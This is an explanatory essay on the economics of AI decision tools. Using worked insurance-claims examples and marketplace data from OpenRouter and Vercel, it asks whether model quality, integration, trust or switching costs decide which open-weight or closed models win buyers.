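# Does the best model win? Open weights, closed models and the market for AI decision tools

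## What buyers of an AI decision tool choose between

An AI decision tool is a product that turns data into a score, a ranking or a recommendation that someone acts on. A hospital's sepsis alarm, for example, uses a patient's pulse, temperature and blood tests to compute the risk of a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a nurse then decides whether to call a doctor. A credit score is another example. Every such tool relies on a model, a mathematical function whose numbers a computer has fitted to past data, and some models are right more often than others. People who build, buy and invest in these tools disagree about how much that difference determines who wins the market. The rival explanations are how well a tool fits the buyer's other software, who holds the data it needs, whom the buyer trusts and how hard it would be to switch to another tool. People also disagree about what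 changes when a developer lets anyone download the model.

Several features of the market favour the best model. Take an insurer that receives 100,000 claims a year and wants a tool to recommend whether to pay each one at once or pass it to a human adjuster for review. Each percentage point of error misdirects 1,000 claims, so that the insurer pays fraudulent claims or makes honest customers wait weeks for their money. Software is also easy to copy, so the best model can in principle serve every insurer at once, and none has to settle for second best. Public rankings show which model is ahead, and a programmer can sometimes switch to another by changing a name in a few lines of code. If insurers were choosing only a model, they would all use the top one and replace it as soon as a better one came out.

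### The layers of a working tool

The economist Taboga writes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) that "what users purchase is not a set of weights but a service." Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025, has 671 billion of them, while a traditional credit-scoring formula may have a few dozen. Weights alone do nothing for an insurer. Following a single insurance claim shows what else the insurer needs.

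Suppose a customer reports a burst pipe and uploads some photographs and a plumber's bill. Data feeds must supply the policy, the customer's earlier claims and the going rate for repairs. Most of this is in the insurer's claims system, which is its system of record (the software that holds an organisation's authoritative data). Better weights can't replace these feeds, because the weights are fixed when training ends. If the customer let the policy lapse last week, even the best model will recommend paying unless it receives that information.

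The harness is the software around a model. It builds the model's prompts (the text the model receives), calls tools such as a fraud database, reads the model's answer and handles errors, such as a photograph that won't open. Coding agents write and test software over many steps, and Taboga attributes much of the quality users observe in them to the harness, the permissions and the connections to the customer's own systems.

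An AI decision tool also needs serving computers, which are the specialised chips, memory and networks that run the model fast enough to be useful. Their capacity limits how many people even a good model can serve at once. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best in the world, and within days it paused new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

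Guarantees are the least visible layer. An insurer wants promises about uptime, security, support and the handling of customers' data, and wants to know who pays if the tool wrongly rejects a few hundred claims. If it downloads weights from a public website, no company has agreed to take responsibility for them.

"The best model" can therefore mean the best weights or the best complete tool. A ranking may already include some of the other layers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two closed models near the top of its comparison, earned their scores as deployed systems with fallbacks, not as bare weights. When Mozilla announced the report's first edition, it said that changing the surrounding software can affect performance more than switching the model. So a buyer who picks the tool with the fewest errors has not necessarily picked the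 best weights. An argument that quality decides has to specify whether it means the quality of the model or of the whole tool. Unless the text says otherwise, quality below means the quality of the model, with the rest of the tool held fixed.

### Closed models, open weights and open source

Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service or through licensed partners, usually large cloud companies. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and often fine-tune, which means train further on their own data. DeepSeek R1 is open-weight, as are OpenAI's GPT-OSS models.

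People often call such models open source, but that term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition for AI that requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the required information about training data. Some developers do release more, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that published its weights, data and training code together.

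Some critics think even this definition is too loose, because when a developer cannot legally share data, such as medical records, it accepts a description of the data instead. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, suggested calling that arrangement "open weights". With weights alone, the insurer can run, test and adapt the model, but it cannot examine what the model learned from, which may matter if a regulator asks why claims from one district keep going to review. The insurer also has to read the licence, because some licences restrict how a downloaded model can be used. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, only half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carried a licence that the Initiative approves.

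Buyers can get a model in one of three ways. They can use the developer's service; an insurer's software, for example, sends each claim over the internet, and the insurer pays by the token, which is roughly a word or part of one. They can use an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells the output. Or they can run the model on their own machines, which keeps claims data in-house but requires chips, specialist staff and a way to test and monitor the results.

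Buyers can usually get a closed model only from its developer or one of the developer's partners. With an open-weight model, all three routes are available. Several providers can offer the same weights, so the cost of renting chips, rather than one vendor's price list, limits what they can charge. The route also affects privacy, whoever made the model. An insurer that sends claims to DeepSeek's own service sends them to a Chinese company. If it runs DeepSeek's weights on a domestic provider's machines, it sends DeepSeek nothing, although, as Taboga points out, any risk in the weights themselves remains.

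### Two distinctions that people run together

Buyers choose between open and closed weights, and separately between integrated and modular products. In an integrated product, one seller supplies the layers together, already fitted to each other. In a modular one, the buyer combines layers from several suppliers and can replace one while keeping the rest. All four combinations are on sale, though the biggest products tend to be either closed and integrated or open and modular. Nathan Lambert, writing in the newsletter Interconnects in early 2026, treats the two distinctions as nearly the same. He writes that closed laboratories gain a great deal from designing weights, harness, tools and servers as one system, while open models "are by their nature not integrated" and need several companies to coordinate in serving them.

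Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, are closed and integrated. In each case, the company that trained the model also wrote the harness and sells the two together as a subscription. Nvidia's Nemotron models are open and meant for modular use by developers and firms that build their own specialised agents. Lindy, a startup that sells AI assistants, illustrates the other two combinations. It used to be a modular buyer of a closed model, renting Claude and putting it inside its own software. Then, as Taboga recounts from press reports, it moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Lindy's customers still buy a finished assistant and never handle any weights. Their closed product is now built on an open-weight model, though most of them would have no reason to notice.

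The insurer could buy its claims tool in any of the same four forms.

| | Integrated | Modular |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | A finished claims product from the company that trained the model | The insurer's own harness, calling a closed model that it rents by the token |
| Open weights | A finished claims product from a vendor that runs a downloaded model inside it | The insurer's own harness, with downloaded weights on its own or a provider's machines |

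Evidence about buyers' choices is hard to interpret when it mixes these distinctions. If more insurers choose a finished product from a closed laboratory than choose to assemble a tool around downloaded weights, they may want the closed model, or they may want to avoid the assembly. Only a comparison within one row or one column of the table can separate these explanations, and sales figures are seldom sorted that way.

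### Use, revenue and profit

Market capture means holding a large and lasting share of a market, whether measured by use, revenue or profit. Each measure can have a different leader, and the AI industry as a whole is a clear example in late 2026.

OpenAI leads in use, at least among consumers. ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users in July 2026, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). The size of its lead depends on how use is counted. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives ChatGPT's share of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September, but only three months earlier *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) had reported a minority share. The two figures probably measure different things, since growth over one summer is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. A count of sessions,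 for example, gives heavy users more weight than a count of people does.

Anthropic, however, leads OpenAI on revenue. It took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because Anthropic's includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic had passed OpenAI only one quarter earlier, so it is too soon to call its lead lasting.

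Neither company made an operating profit that quarter. Anthropic lost $567 million on operations, which it attributed mainly to buying computing power at short notice and high prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that the company was profitable on an adjusted basis, which excludes stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. The money went instead to NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in the computers that run AI models. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its own third quarter, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts its net income at $65.3 billion, which is more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

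Open-weight models show the same split, with a much larger share of use than of revenue. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that they handled about a third of AI use but brought in 4% of the revenue; the Open Source Initiative, also citing Mozilla, puts their share of use at 20% of tokens. Lambert expects the total value created around open models to exceed that of OpenAI and Anthropic one day, but to be spread over so many companies that no single one stands out. If so, one kind of model could account for most of the use without any single supplier dominating the market.

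These totals cover chatbots, coding agents and everything else that runs on AI. The market for claims tools could have different leaders, and a vendor could dominate it without training a model.

### Three positions on what decides

One view is that buyers choose the best tool. Lambert argues that people who depend on coding agents "will always pay more for the best rather than settle for good enough", because a better agent visibly raises their output. He says he would pay $2,000 a month himself. If insurers behave the same way, market shares should follow the rankings and change soon after they do.

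Another position is that quality matters up to a threshold, beyond which buyers choose on other grounds. Lambert describes this pattern too, among firms that build in-house tools for narrow tasks. They look for a model that performs well enough, set it up at some expense, and do not replace it later. Suppose the insurer's current model sorts 94% of claims correctly and a rival sorts 96%. An insurer that needs 95% will switch, but one that needs only 93% has no strong reason to and will compare prices and contracts instead. This position therefore differs from the quality position partly over where the threshold lies. In work where no level of performance is ever enough, buyers would behave the same way under both.

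The most sceptical position is that complementary assets decide which seller wins, whether or not its model meets the bar. These assets are what a seller needs besides the invention to profit from it, such as distribution, support and data. Taboga tells investors to watch who owns them rather than the leaderboard, which changes every few weeks. On this view, the insurer may stay with the vendor that already runs its claims system even while that vendor's model falls short, because the vendor can rent or download a better one and put it into the same product. The rival with the 96% model would then do best to sell it to the vendor. But Taboga thinks a large enough saving can still lead customers to switch, as it did when Lindy left Claude.

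## How quality, integration and switching costs combine in a purchase

An insurer that considers a more accurate claims tool has to set the gain in accuracy against everything else that would change, so it helps to put every item in dollars. Suppose the insurer expects to keep whichever tool it chooses for three years. The net value of a tool over those years is

*U* = *vq* + *i* + *t* − *p* − *s*

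Here *q* is the tool's accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three years, and *v* is what each point is worth to the insurer. The term *i* stands for integration, the value of the tool's fit with the insurer's other software, such as the time staff save by not copying claims from one screen to another. Trust, *t*, is what the insurer would pay for the vendor's guarantees and reputation. The price is *p*. The switching cost, *s*, is what the insurer must spend or risk to move, and it is zero for the tool it already has. The insurer gains by switching if

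*v*Δ*q* + Δ*i* + Δ*t* − Δ*p* > *s*

where Δ means the new tool's figure minus the old tool's. People who expect the best model to win think that *v*Δ*q* is usually the largest term. On the threshold view, *v* drops to almost nothing once accuracy is good enough. Sceptics think that *i*, *t* and *s* outweigh accuracy, so the sale goes to whoever already supplies the integration and the trust.

Economists call a difference between products vertical if all buyers would rank the products the same way at equal prices, and horizontal if the ranking depends on the buyer. Accuracy is a vertical difference, because no insurer prefers more errors. Fit with an insurer's claims system is horizontal, because a tool built for one system is worth more to the insurers that run it. Vertical differences favour a single leader, while horizontal differences leave room for several sellers to last. Even when tools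 differ only in accuracy, an insurer that loses little money from errors may buy a less accurate one at a lower price.

Models themselves also differ horizontally. Taboga points to the formats they handle and their style. A text-only model is no use for photographs of a burst pipe, however high it ranks, and a terse, technical manner that suits programmers may annoy a policyholder. Developers also sell families of models at different speeds and prices, so a rival that matches the most capable model in a family does not displace the rest.

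### A better tool that staff use less

The formula adds integration to accuracy, but integration also affects how much of the accuracy reaches actual decisions. Staff may skip a tool that needs a separate login. If they follow the tool on a share *u* of claims and decide the rest themselves, then

effective accuracy = *u*·*a* + (1 − *u*)·*h*

where *a* is the tool's accuracy and *h* is the accuracy of staff working alone.

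In an invented case, staff alone sort 85% of claims correctly. An embedded tool, which opens inside the claims screen, is right 92% of the time, and staff use it on 95% of claims. Overall accuracy is then 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 85 = 91.65%. A rival tool is right 94% of the time, but it sits outside the claims screen and staff use it on only 60% of claims, so overall accuracy is 0.60 × 94 + 0.40 × 85 = 90.4%. Although the embedded tool is less accurate, choosing it raises overall accuracy by 1.25 points, or 1,250 more correctly sorted claims in every 100,000.

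This result is easy to reverse. The two tools would be level if staff used the rival on 74% of claims, so a modest investment in connecting it might be enough to put it ahead. More accurate staff would also reverse the result, because a tool adds *u*(*a* − *h*) to the staff's own accuracy. If staff are right 90% of the time, the embedded tool adds 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points and the rival adds 0.60 × 4 = 2.4. When staff are already nearly as accurate as the tool, a two-point lead is a large part of what any tool can add.

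The calculation also assumes that staff choose at random which claims to run through the tool. If they use the rival for the hardest 60%, they may get most of its benefit. Errors also differ in cost. At $3 per misdirected claim, the embedded tool's advantage is worth $3,750 a year on 100,000 claims, which is less than the loss from a single $10,000 fraud that only the rival catches.

### How long a lead has to last

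Now suppose that staff would use either tool equally, and that the insurer is larger, with 1 million claims a year. These figures are invented too. The new tool is two percentage points more accurate, so it prevents 20,000 errors a year, which saves $60,000 at $3 per error. It is also $40,000 a year cheaper. Switching costs $250,000 once, for connecting systems, testing and retraining. The insurer keeps the lower price for all three years, but the old vendor may catch up on accuracy before then.

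| | Lead lasts three years | Lead lasts six months |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fewer errors | $180,000 | $30,000 |
| Savings from the lower price | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Total gain | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of moving | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Net result | $50,000 gain | $100,000 loss |

The lead has to last about 26 months to cover the cost of moving. That time would be shorter if errors cost more, and at $13 an error instead of $3, the six-month lead would be enough to break even. The current vendor could keep the customer without improving its model by matching the rival's price, because the three-year lead alone would be worth $180,000, which is less than the cost of moving. An insurer a tenth of the size would gain only $18,000 from the same lead, but much of the migration work would be just as large.

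Leads at the top of the model rankings can be short. Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index at its release. Taboga notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days later, and it immediately ranked first. If an insurer expects its vendor to install a comparable model within months, it should count a rival's better model as an advantage only for those months.

The size of *s* depends on what the buyer is replacing. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that switching costs between models are minimal, because the leading models perform similarly and routing software lets customers change providers easily. They expect competition to push the price of using a model towards the cost of producing its tokens. Taboga considers switching costs substantial, counting stored conversations, access permissions, connections to other programs and in-house tests written around one model's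 behaviour. But most of these belong to the product around the model, and Narayanan and Kapur agree that products are much harder to swap than models. A claims vendor may therefore be able to change its model quickly while its customers remain tied to the vendor.

According to *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper on competition in generative AI, enterprises are probably wary of lock-in after earlier digital transitions, and many deal with several providers at once, a practice called multi-homing. The insurer could do this by keeping its embedded tool for routine claims and sending suspicious ones to a stronger model. It would pay for a second connection but not a full migration.

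### Low prices first, higher prices later

Vendors also consider switching costs when they set prices. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the theory and defines a switching cost as an investment specific to the current seller that a buyer would have to repeat for a new one. That investment may be equipment or the effort of learning how a product works.

Their simplest model has two identical vendors, one customer and two periods. Suppose serving the insurer costs a vendor $500,000 per period and switching costs the insurer $250,000. In the second period a rival cannot offer less than $500,000 without losing money, so the current vendor can charge just under $750,000 and keep the customer. Both vendors foresee this extra $250,000 and compete for it by cutting the first-period price to $250,000. In general, if the vendor's costs in the two periods are *c*₁ and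 *c*₂ and the switching cost is *s*, the prices are *c*₁ − *s* in the first period and *c*₂ + *s* in the second. The insurer pays $1 million in total, the same as it would have paid without any switching cost.

In practice the two effects seldom cancel completely. Vendors may spend the expected profit on advertising instead of discounts. Very low opening prices may also attract customers who leave as soon as the offer ends. A vendor that has to charge old and new customers the same price tends to keep it high if many of its customers are locked in, which lets its rivals charge more too. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices and profits overall. They also find that switching costs can help a small entrant that pursues new customers, but that they hinder a large one that has to win over other sellers' customers.

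Another of their observations, that a seller can exploit locked-in customers with low quality as well as high prices, may matter more for AI tools. For the larger insurer in the invented example, a point of accuracy is worth $90,000 over three years, and leaving its current tool costs $250,000. At equal prices, that tool could fall almost 2.8 points behind a rival before the insurer had a reason to switch. Vendors would then compete hardest on quality for customers who have not yet chosen a tool.

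### Who profits from an invention

A tool can win customers and still earn its inventor little. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 article, Teece asks why this happens so often. One of his main examples is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could copy the scanner's essential features by taking one apart. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention, and another company had to rescue EMI because its scanner business had collapsed.

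The IBM PC of 1981 is the opposite case. Its design was ordinary and most of its parts were standard, but IBM had a trusted name and access to shops. It also published technical details that let other firms write software for the machine. IBM estimated that at least 3,000 hardware and software products were available for it by mid-1983.

Neither case shows that the quality of an invention is unimportant. In Teece's account, who profits from an invention depends partly on how easily rivals can copy it. If patents or secrecy keep them out, the inventor is almost certain to profit for a time, and can use that time to build or hire whatever it lacks. If copying is easy, much of the profit goes to whoever controls the complementary assets, provided these are hard to obtain. Almost anyone can hire a factory to make running shoes, but a specialised sales network takes years to build and requires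 money that its owner cannot recover. Complementary assets matter little while firms are still competing over a product's basic design, but they become critical once one design has won and price matters more.

Publishing a model's weights makes it trivial to copy, so on this reasoning the developer of an open-weight model needs complementary assets to profit from it. Closed weights are a trade secret, but secrecy helps only as long as rivals cannot build something comparable. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, applied Teece's framework to generative AI in 2024. It predicted that secrecy would fail, but that a few incumbents would still dominate by controlling complementary assets such as computing power, the capacity to serve models and data from users. Moonshot fits only part of that forecast, because its serving capacity held it back as predicted, but it came from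 outside the established technology giants.

### What openness does to later competition

An AI developer can partly choose how easy its technology is to copy, which most of Teece's inventors could not. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies that choice in a mathematical model with three firms and two periods. An incumbent developer sells access to its AI model, and a deployer, such as the vendor of a claims tool, adapts it into a product. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival AI model, and the deployer decides whether to stay with the incumbent.

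In the first period the incumbent sets a high or a low fee and a level of openness, η. Openness measures how far everything the developer releases, including documentation, tools and usage rights as well as downloadable weights, lowers the cost of adaptation. A product of quality *Q* costs the deployer *cQ*²/(1 + η) to build, where *c* sets the general level of costs. Each improvement in quality costs more than the one before, and greater openness lowers the cost of all of them.

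By running the product, the deployer learns how the incumbent's AI model behaves. This experience divides its later cost of adapting the same AI model by 1 + *kQ*, where *k* is the strength of the learning. But the tools and configurations that the incumbent published also help with the rival's AI model, and they divide the cost of adapting that one by 1 + η. In the second period both developers charge the same low fee and are equally open, so the deployer stays if

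*kQ* ≥ η

with *Q* and η both taken from the first period. The deployer stays, in other words, if its experience saves it at least as much as the incumbent's disclosures would save it on the rival.

The incumbent's best strategy depends on *k*. If learning is weak, it opens fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave later, a strategy that Xu and colleagues call Harvest. If learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness to retain the deployer (Defend). If learning is stronger still, it cuts the fee to encourage use, and the deployer gains enough extra experience that the incumbent can open up again without losing it (Dominate). In their illustration, openness starts at its maximum of 1.5, drops to about 0.3 when Defend begins, rises gradually to about 0.4 and then jumps to about 1.1 at the switch to Dominate. A developer's openness is therefore a poor guide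 to whether its customers will leave, since it is high both when the developer expects to lose them and when it is confident of keeping them.

A rule that forces full openness can backfire in this setting. A developer that kept its fee low to retain the deployer can no longer retain it, so it raises the fee. The deployer may then invest less in its product at first, even though adaptation has become easier. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if the early loss exceeds the later gain from a rival that is cheaper to adapt. The trap can disappear when the deployer's experience carries over to the new AI model. A merger between developer and deployer removes the fee between them but ties the product to one AI model. It raises their joint profit and benefits users when learning is strong, but it can lower that profit and leave users worse off when learning is weak.

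This analysis cannot show whether quality decides a purchase, because it assumes that the competing AI models are about equally capable. It also includes only one deployer, which plans its adaptation work one period at a time. It assumes that the developer sets the price of running its own AI model. This fits Alibaba, which releases its Qwen models openly and sells access to them through its own cloud, but it fits less well when many inference providers sell the same weights. Xu and colleagues do not estimate *k*, but they suggest doing so by giving teams different amounts of experience with one AI model and then comparing how much work the teams need to adapt that model and a rival to a new task.

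### Weights as one input among several

Taboga argues that when someone publishes excellent weights, the seller of a finished service keeps all its other layers, because the download doesn't include them. Only buyers equipped to run a model themselves can turn the weights into a working service, and Taboga considers these buyers an important but small part of the market. For everyone else, the release is at most a partial substitute for what they already buy. The most exposed sellers are those that offer little beyond a near-frontier model at a near-frontier price, and he reads the stock market's reaction to Kimi K3 as consistent with this.

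He also concedes that open models already match closed ones on several valuable tasks at a small fraction of the cost. He accepts that the layers protecting today's leaders could become cheap too. Serving capacity, for example, might become cheap if Chinese chipmakers became strong competitors. And he grants that a company that depends too heavily on selling access to its model could lose its margins before it has built much around the model.

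Even so, his premise does not establish that complementary assets decide the winner. If weights are one input among several, good weights are not enough to win, but better weights may still add a lot once the other inputs are in place, because complements raise each other's value. Effective accuracy works the same way. Because *u* multiplies (*a* − *h*), an insurer whose staff use a tool on every claim gains more from each extra point of accuracy than one whose staff use it on half.

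The quality position is strongest on hard tasks. Suppose that staff judge 85% of suspected frauds correctly and an embedded tool judges only 80% correctly. If staff follow the tool on 95% of these claims, effective accuracy falls to 80.25%, and smoother integration lowers it further by leading staff to follow the tool more often. Customer support and contractual guarantees cannot turn this loss into a gain. A better harness or more data may raise the tool's accuracy, but only as far as the model can use them.

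Long tasks magnify small differences between models. If a model has an independent chance ε of making a mistake at each step, it completes *T* steps without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)^*T*. An agent that investigates a suspicious claim in 100 steps would finish without a mistake 37% of the time if its error rate per step were 1%, and 61% of the time if it were 0.5%. Taboga uses this arithmetic to explain why distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may produce copies that do badly on long tasks. The copy learns the original's answers but not how to recover from its own mistakes. The calculation exaggerates the gap between models that can recover, though the ability to recover is itself part of a model's quality.

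A defender of Taboga could answer that the vendor with the customers will rent the better model. That works if several developers sell comparable models, as Narayanan and Kapur expect, but it fails if one developer is far ahead on the task that matters and keeps its best model for its own products. Narayanan and Kapur mention Lambert's prediction that the leading laboratories will let the business of renting out models decline to protect products with higher margins. The claims vendor would still have its contracts and its connections to the insurer's records, but its competitor would control the better model, the one input the vendor could not replace.

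## How far model quality moves demand

A claims vendor that can't get the best model is in trouble only if its customers would leave to get it. This is easiest to test in a market where switching is almost effortless (*s* is close to zero) and buyers reach every model through the same software. Integration and trust then differ little between models, so buyers choose mostly on quality and price. OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models, comes close to this. If buyers ignored quality there, they would be unlikely to choose on it anywhere else.

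### A marketplace where switching is easy

A programmer connects an app to OpenRouter once and can then switch between models from nearly every developer by changing one name in the code. They pay the listed price plus a fee of about 5%. OpenRouter also publishes how many tokens each model handles, so economists can watch buyers move between models from week to week.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical buyers of AI. Most of them build apps, and about half of the tokens go to programming. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and large companies with negotiated contracts. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put OpenRouter at just under 1% of the market for running models. It has grown quickly since, and Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, count 164 trillion tokens a week by October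 2026. Zhang, Zhang and Xu expect companies with carefully tested systems to change models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers do. An insurer should therefore treat the OpenRouter results as closer to an upper limit on how readily it would change models than to a forecast.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's figures with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud of what each business customer used between July 2023 and June 2025. Azure's customers probably include more established firms, but the only widely used models it offered in those years came from OpenAI. A 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* uses only OpenRouter data, so the findings about individual firms come from the earlier paper.

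### What a better model gains

The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens that month, up from about 30% in September. None of them was on sale in February. Demirer and colleagues show that token share also shifted between developers. Anthropic peaked at half of all tokens early in the year, Google passed 40% by midyear, and in late August xAI took share from both with a cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1.

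Fashion or discounts could also produce this much turnover. To find out whether it follows quality, Zhang and colleagues gave each of 261 model versions a capability score based on its benchmark results. They then compared versions from the same developer, allowing for speed and other features. In their main estimate, a version's share of tokens is proportional to

*e*^(2.74*k*) × *p*^(−0.69)

where *k* is capability in standard deviations and *p* is price. An extra standard deviation multiplies the share by about 15, at least while that share is small. The paid models in use improved by roughly one standard deviation a year, so a model three months ahead of an otherwise identical rival would get about twice the rival's share. It would also have to keep improving. The typical leading version loses half of its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and retains about 4% a year later.

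The formula also implies that a model three months ahead could charge 2.7 times its rival's price and still have the same market share. This probably overstates the premium. Expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. If buyers were twice as sensitive as they look, the three-month lead would support a price 1.6 times the rival's. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, found that a 1% price rise cut demand by about 0.8%, or by 1.1% under a different assumption about the size of the market.

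Demirer and colleagues avoided the problem of unmeasured quality by comparing providers that sell the same open-weight model. They controlled for anything that affected a model's popularity on a given day and for lasting differences between providers, so the estimate rests mainly on cases in which one provider changed its price relative to the others. A 1% higher price went with 1.11% fewer tokens. The figure was only 0.55% when they controlled just for the date and a few technical features, because better models cost more and still attract users. A 1.11% drop is modest for identical weights, and some of it may come from OpenRouter's routing software, which factors in price when it picks a provider. The estimate covers only the choice between sellers of one model, so it doesn't measure how much more buyers would pay for a better model.

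### Demand for quality differs by task

No single model led in every use. Demirer and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on an index that combines eight benchmarks, then averaged the scores of the models people chose for each task. The average was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. The best available model scored above 0.7, but buyers did not think it was worth its price for most work, and about nine in ten tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less.

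Zhang and colleagues estimated separately how strongly each use responds to capability and how quickly a leading version loses its share there.

| Use | Effect of one more standard deviation of capability on share | Time for a leading version's share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | × 21 | 9 weeks |
| Finance | × 9 | 19 weeks |
| Health | × 5 | 38 weeks |
| Law | × 5 | 22 weeks |
| Translation | × 6 | No decline |
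| Trivia | × 2 | 37 weeks |

The multipliers come from April 2024 to May 2025 and are imprecise, so only the gap between programming and trivia is clear. When Zhang and colleagues included data up to October 2026, the multiplier was 7 for programming and below 2 for finance, health and law. Part of the drop from the earlier estimates is an artefact, because the later data cover only the fifty largest models in each use. But demand also became less responsive to capability across OpenRouter as a whole, with the multiplier falling from about 24 before May 2025 to about 13 afterwards, as traffic concentrated on a few leading models of similar capability.

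Finance, health and law are the uses closest to AI decision tools, and in all three, model quality affected demand less than in programming. The harm an error could do doesn't fully explain the difference. Demirer and colleagues found that people paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for legal work and $1.40 for search engine optimisation, which helps web pages rank higher in search results. Perhaps much of the legal work was routine, such as summarising documents. A request about law also need not come from a tool that recommends legal decisions.

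### The premium in coding and long agentic work

The clearest sign that some buyers pay for the best model comes from Vercel, which hosts web applications and runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter. Its customers can switch to another developer's model by changing one line of code. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Anthropic still collected 65% of spending in July on 30% of the tokens, at an average price per token 4.4 times that of all other developers. In coding agents, the gateway's largest use, Anthropic took more than 80% of spending, although DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens.

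The 4.4 figure compares different kinds of work. Anthropic sells no very cheap model, so customers with simple tasks go elsewhere and lower the average price per token at other companies. Vercel also values tokens at list prices, which ignores discounts. Even so, customers kept choosing Anthropic for their most demanding work when much cheaper tokens were available. The same willingness to pay may help explain why Anthropic leads OpenAI in revenue but not in use.

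The premium for the best model can be worth paying in coding. Suppose a task costs $2 in tokens with the best model and $0.50 with a cheaper one, and a programmer takes half an hour to repair each failure, at a cost of $50. The best model pays for itself if it prevents three failures in every 100 tasks. At the same token prices, an insurer that loses $3 on each misdirected claim would need it to prevent 50 errors in every 100 claims, which is impossible if the cheaper model is already right 92% of the time and makes only eight.

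Lambert expects the premium to last. In Interconnects he compares settling for a cheaper model to buying an Android phone instead of an iPhone and putting up with many small annoyances to save money. He thinks the returns to performance are even higher at work. If greater intelligence eventually stops making models more useful, he expects the leading laboratories to compete on speed or efficiency, so there would still be a best product to pay for. He also admits that many companies are probably pushing agents on staff who get very little out of them, so some of today's spending isn't evidence of high returns.

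More recent figures count against Lambert's view. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a platform companies use to manage spending. The leading models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. The average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68. The top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of the business revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, cut their spending per employee by almost 10% in August. The average price can fall even if a premium lasts, simply because companies add a lot of cheap work. On Vercel's gateway, the average price fell in July even as Anthropic's price rose relative to other developers'. The cut by the biggest spenders is harder to reconcile with Lambert's view, but it covers only one month.

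Large companies also seem to buy differently from gateway customers. An earlier survey of their technology chiefs by the venture capital firm a16z put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%, well ahead of Anthropic's, though Anthropic was gaining. The survey's earlier date may explain part of the difference. Companies that sign contracts and connect a supplier to their systems may also respond to quality more slowly than programmers who can switch models by changing one line of code.

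### Whom a new release displaces

A strong new model does not always take customers from every rival, as it should if buyers simply wanted the best model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) plots daily use on OpenRouter around three launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once, but use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, became popular without visibly displacing any other model.

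Demirer and colleagues later found the same contrast in more launches. Claude 4 Sonnet mainly displaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week without changing the trends of other leading models. Grok's success was also partly due to distribution. xAI had made deals with coding apps and subsidised the price, and one popular app, Roo Code, offered the model free.

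Fradkin suggests two explanations for the Sonnet pattern. People who wanted the best coding model may already have been using Sonnet, so the next version was the natural upgrade, or users may have been loyal to the brand. Only the first explanation fits the quality position.

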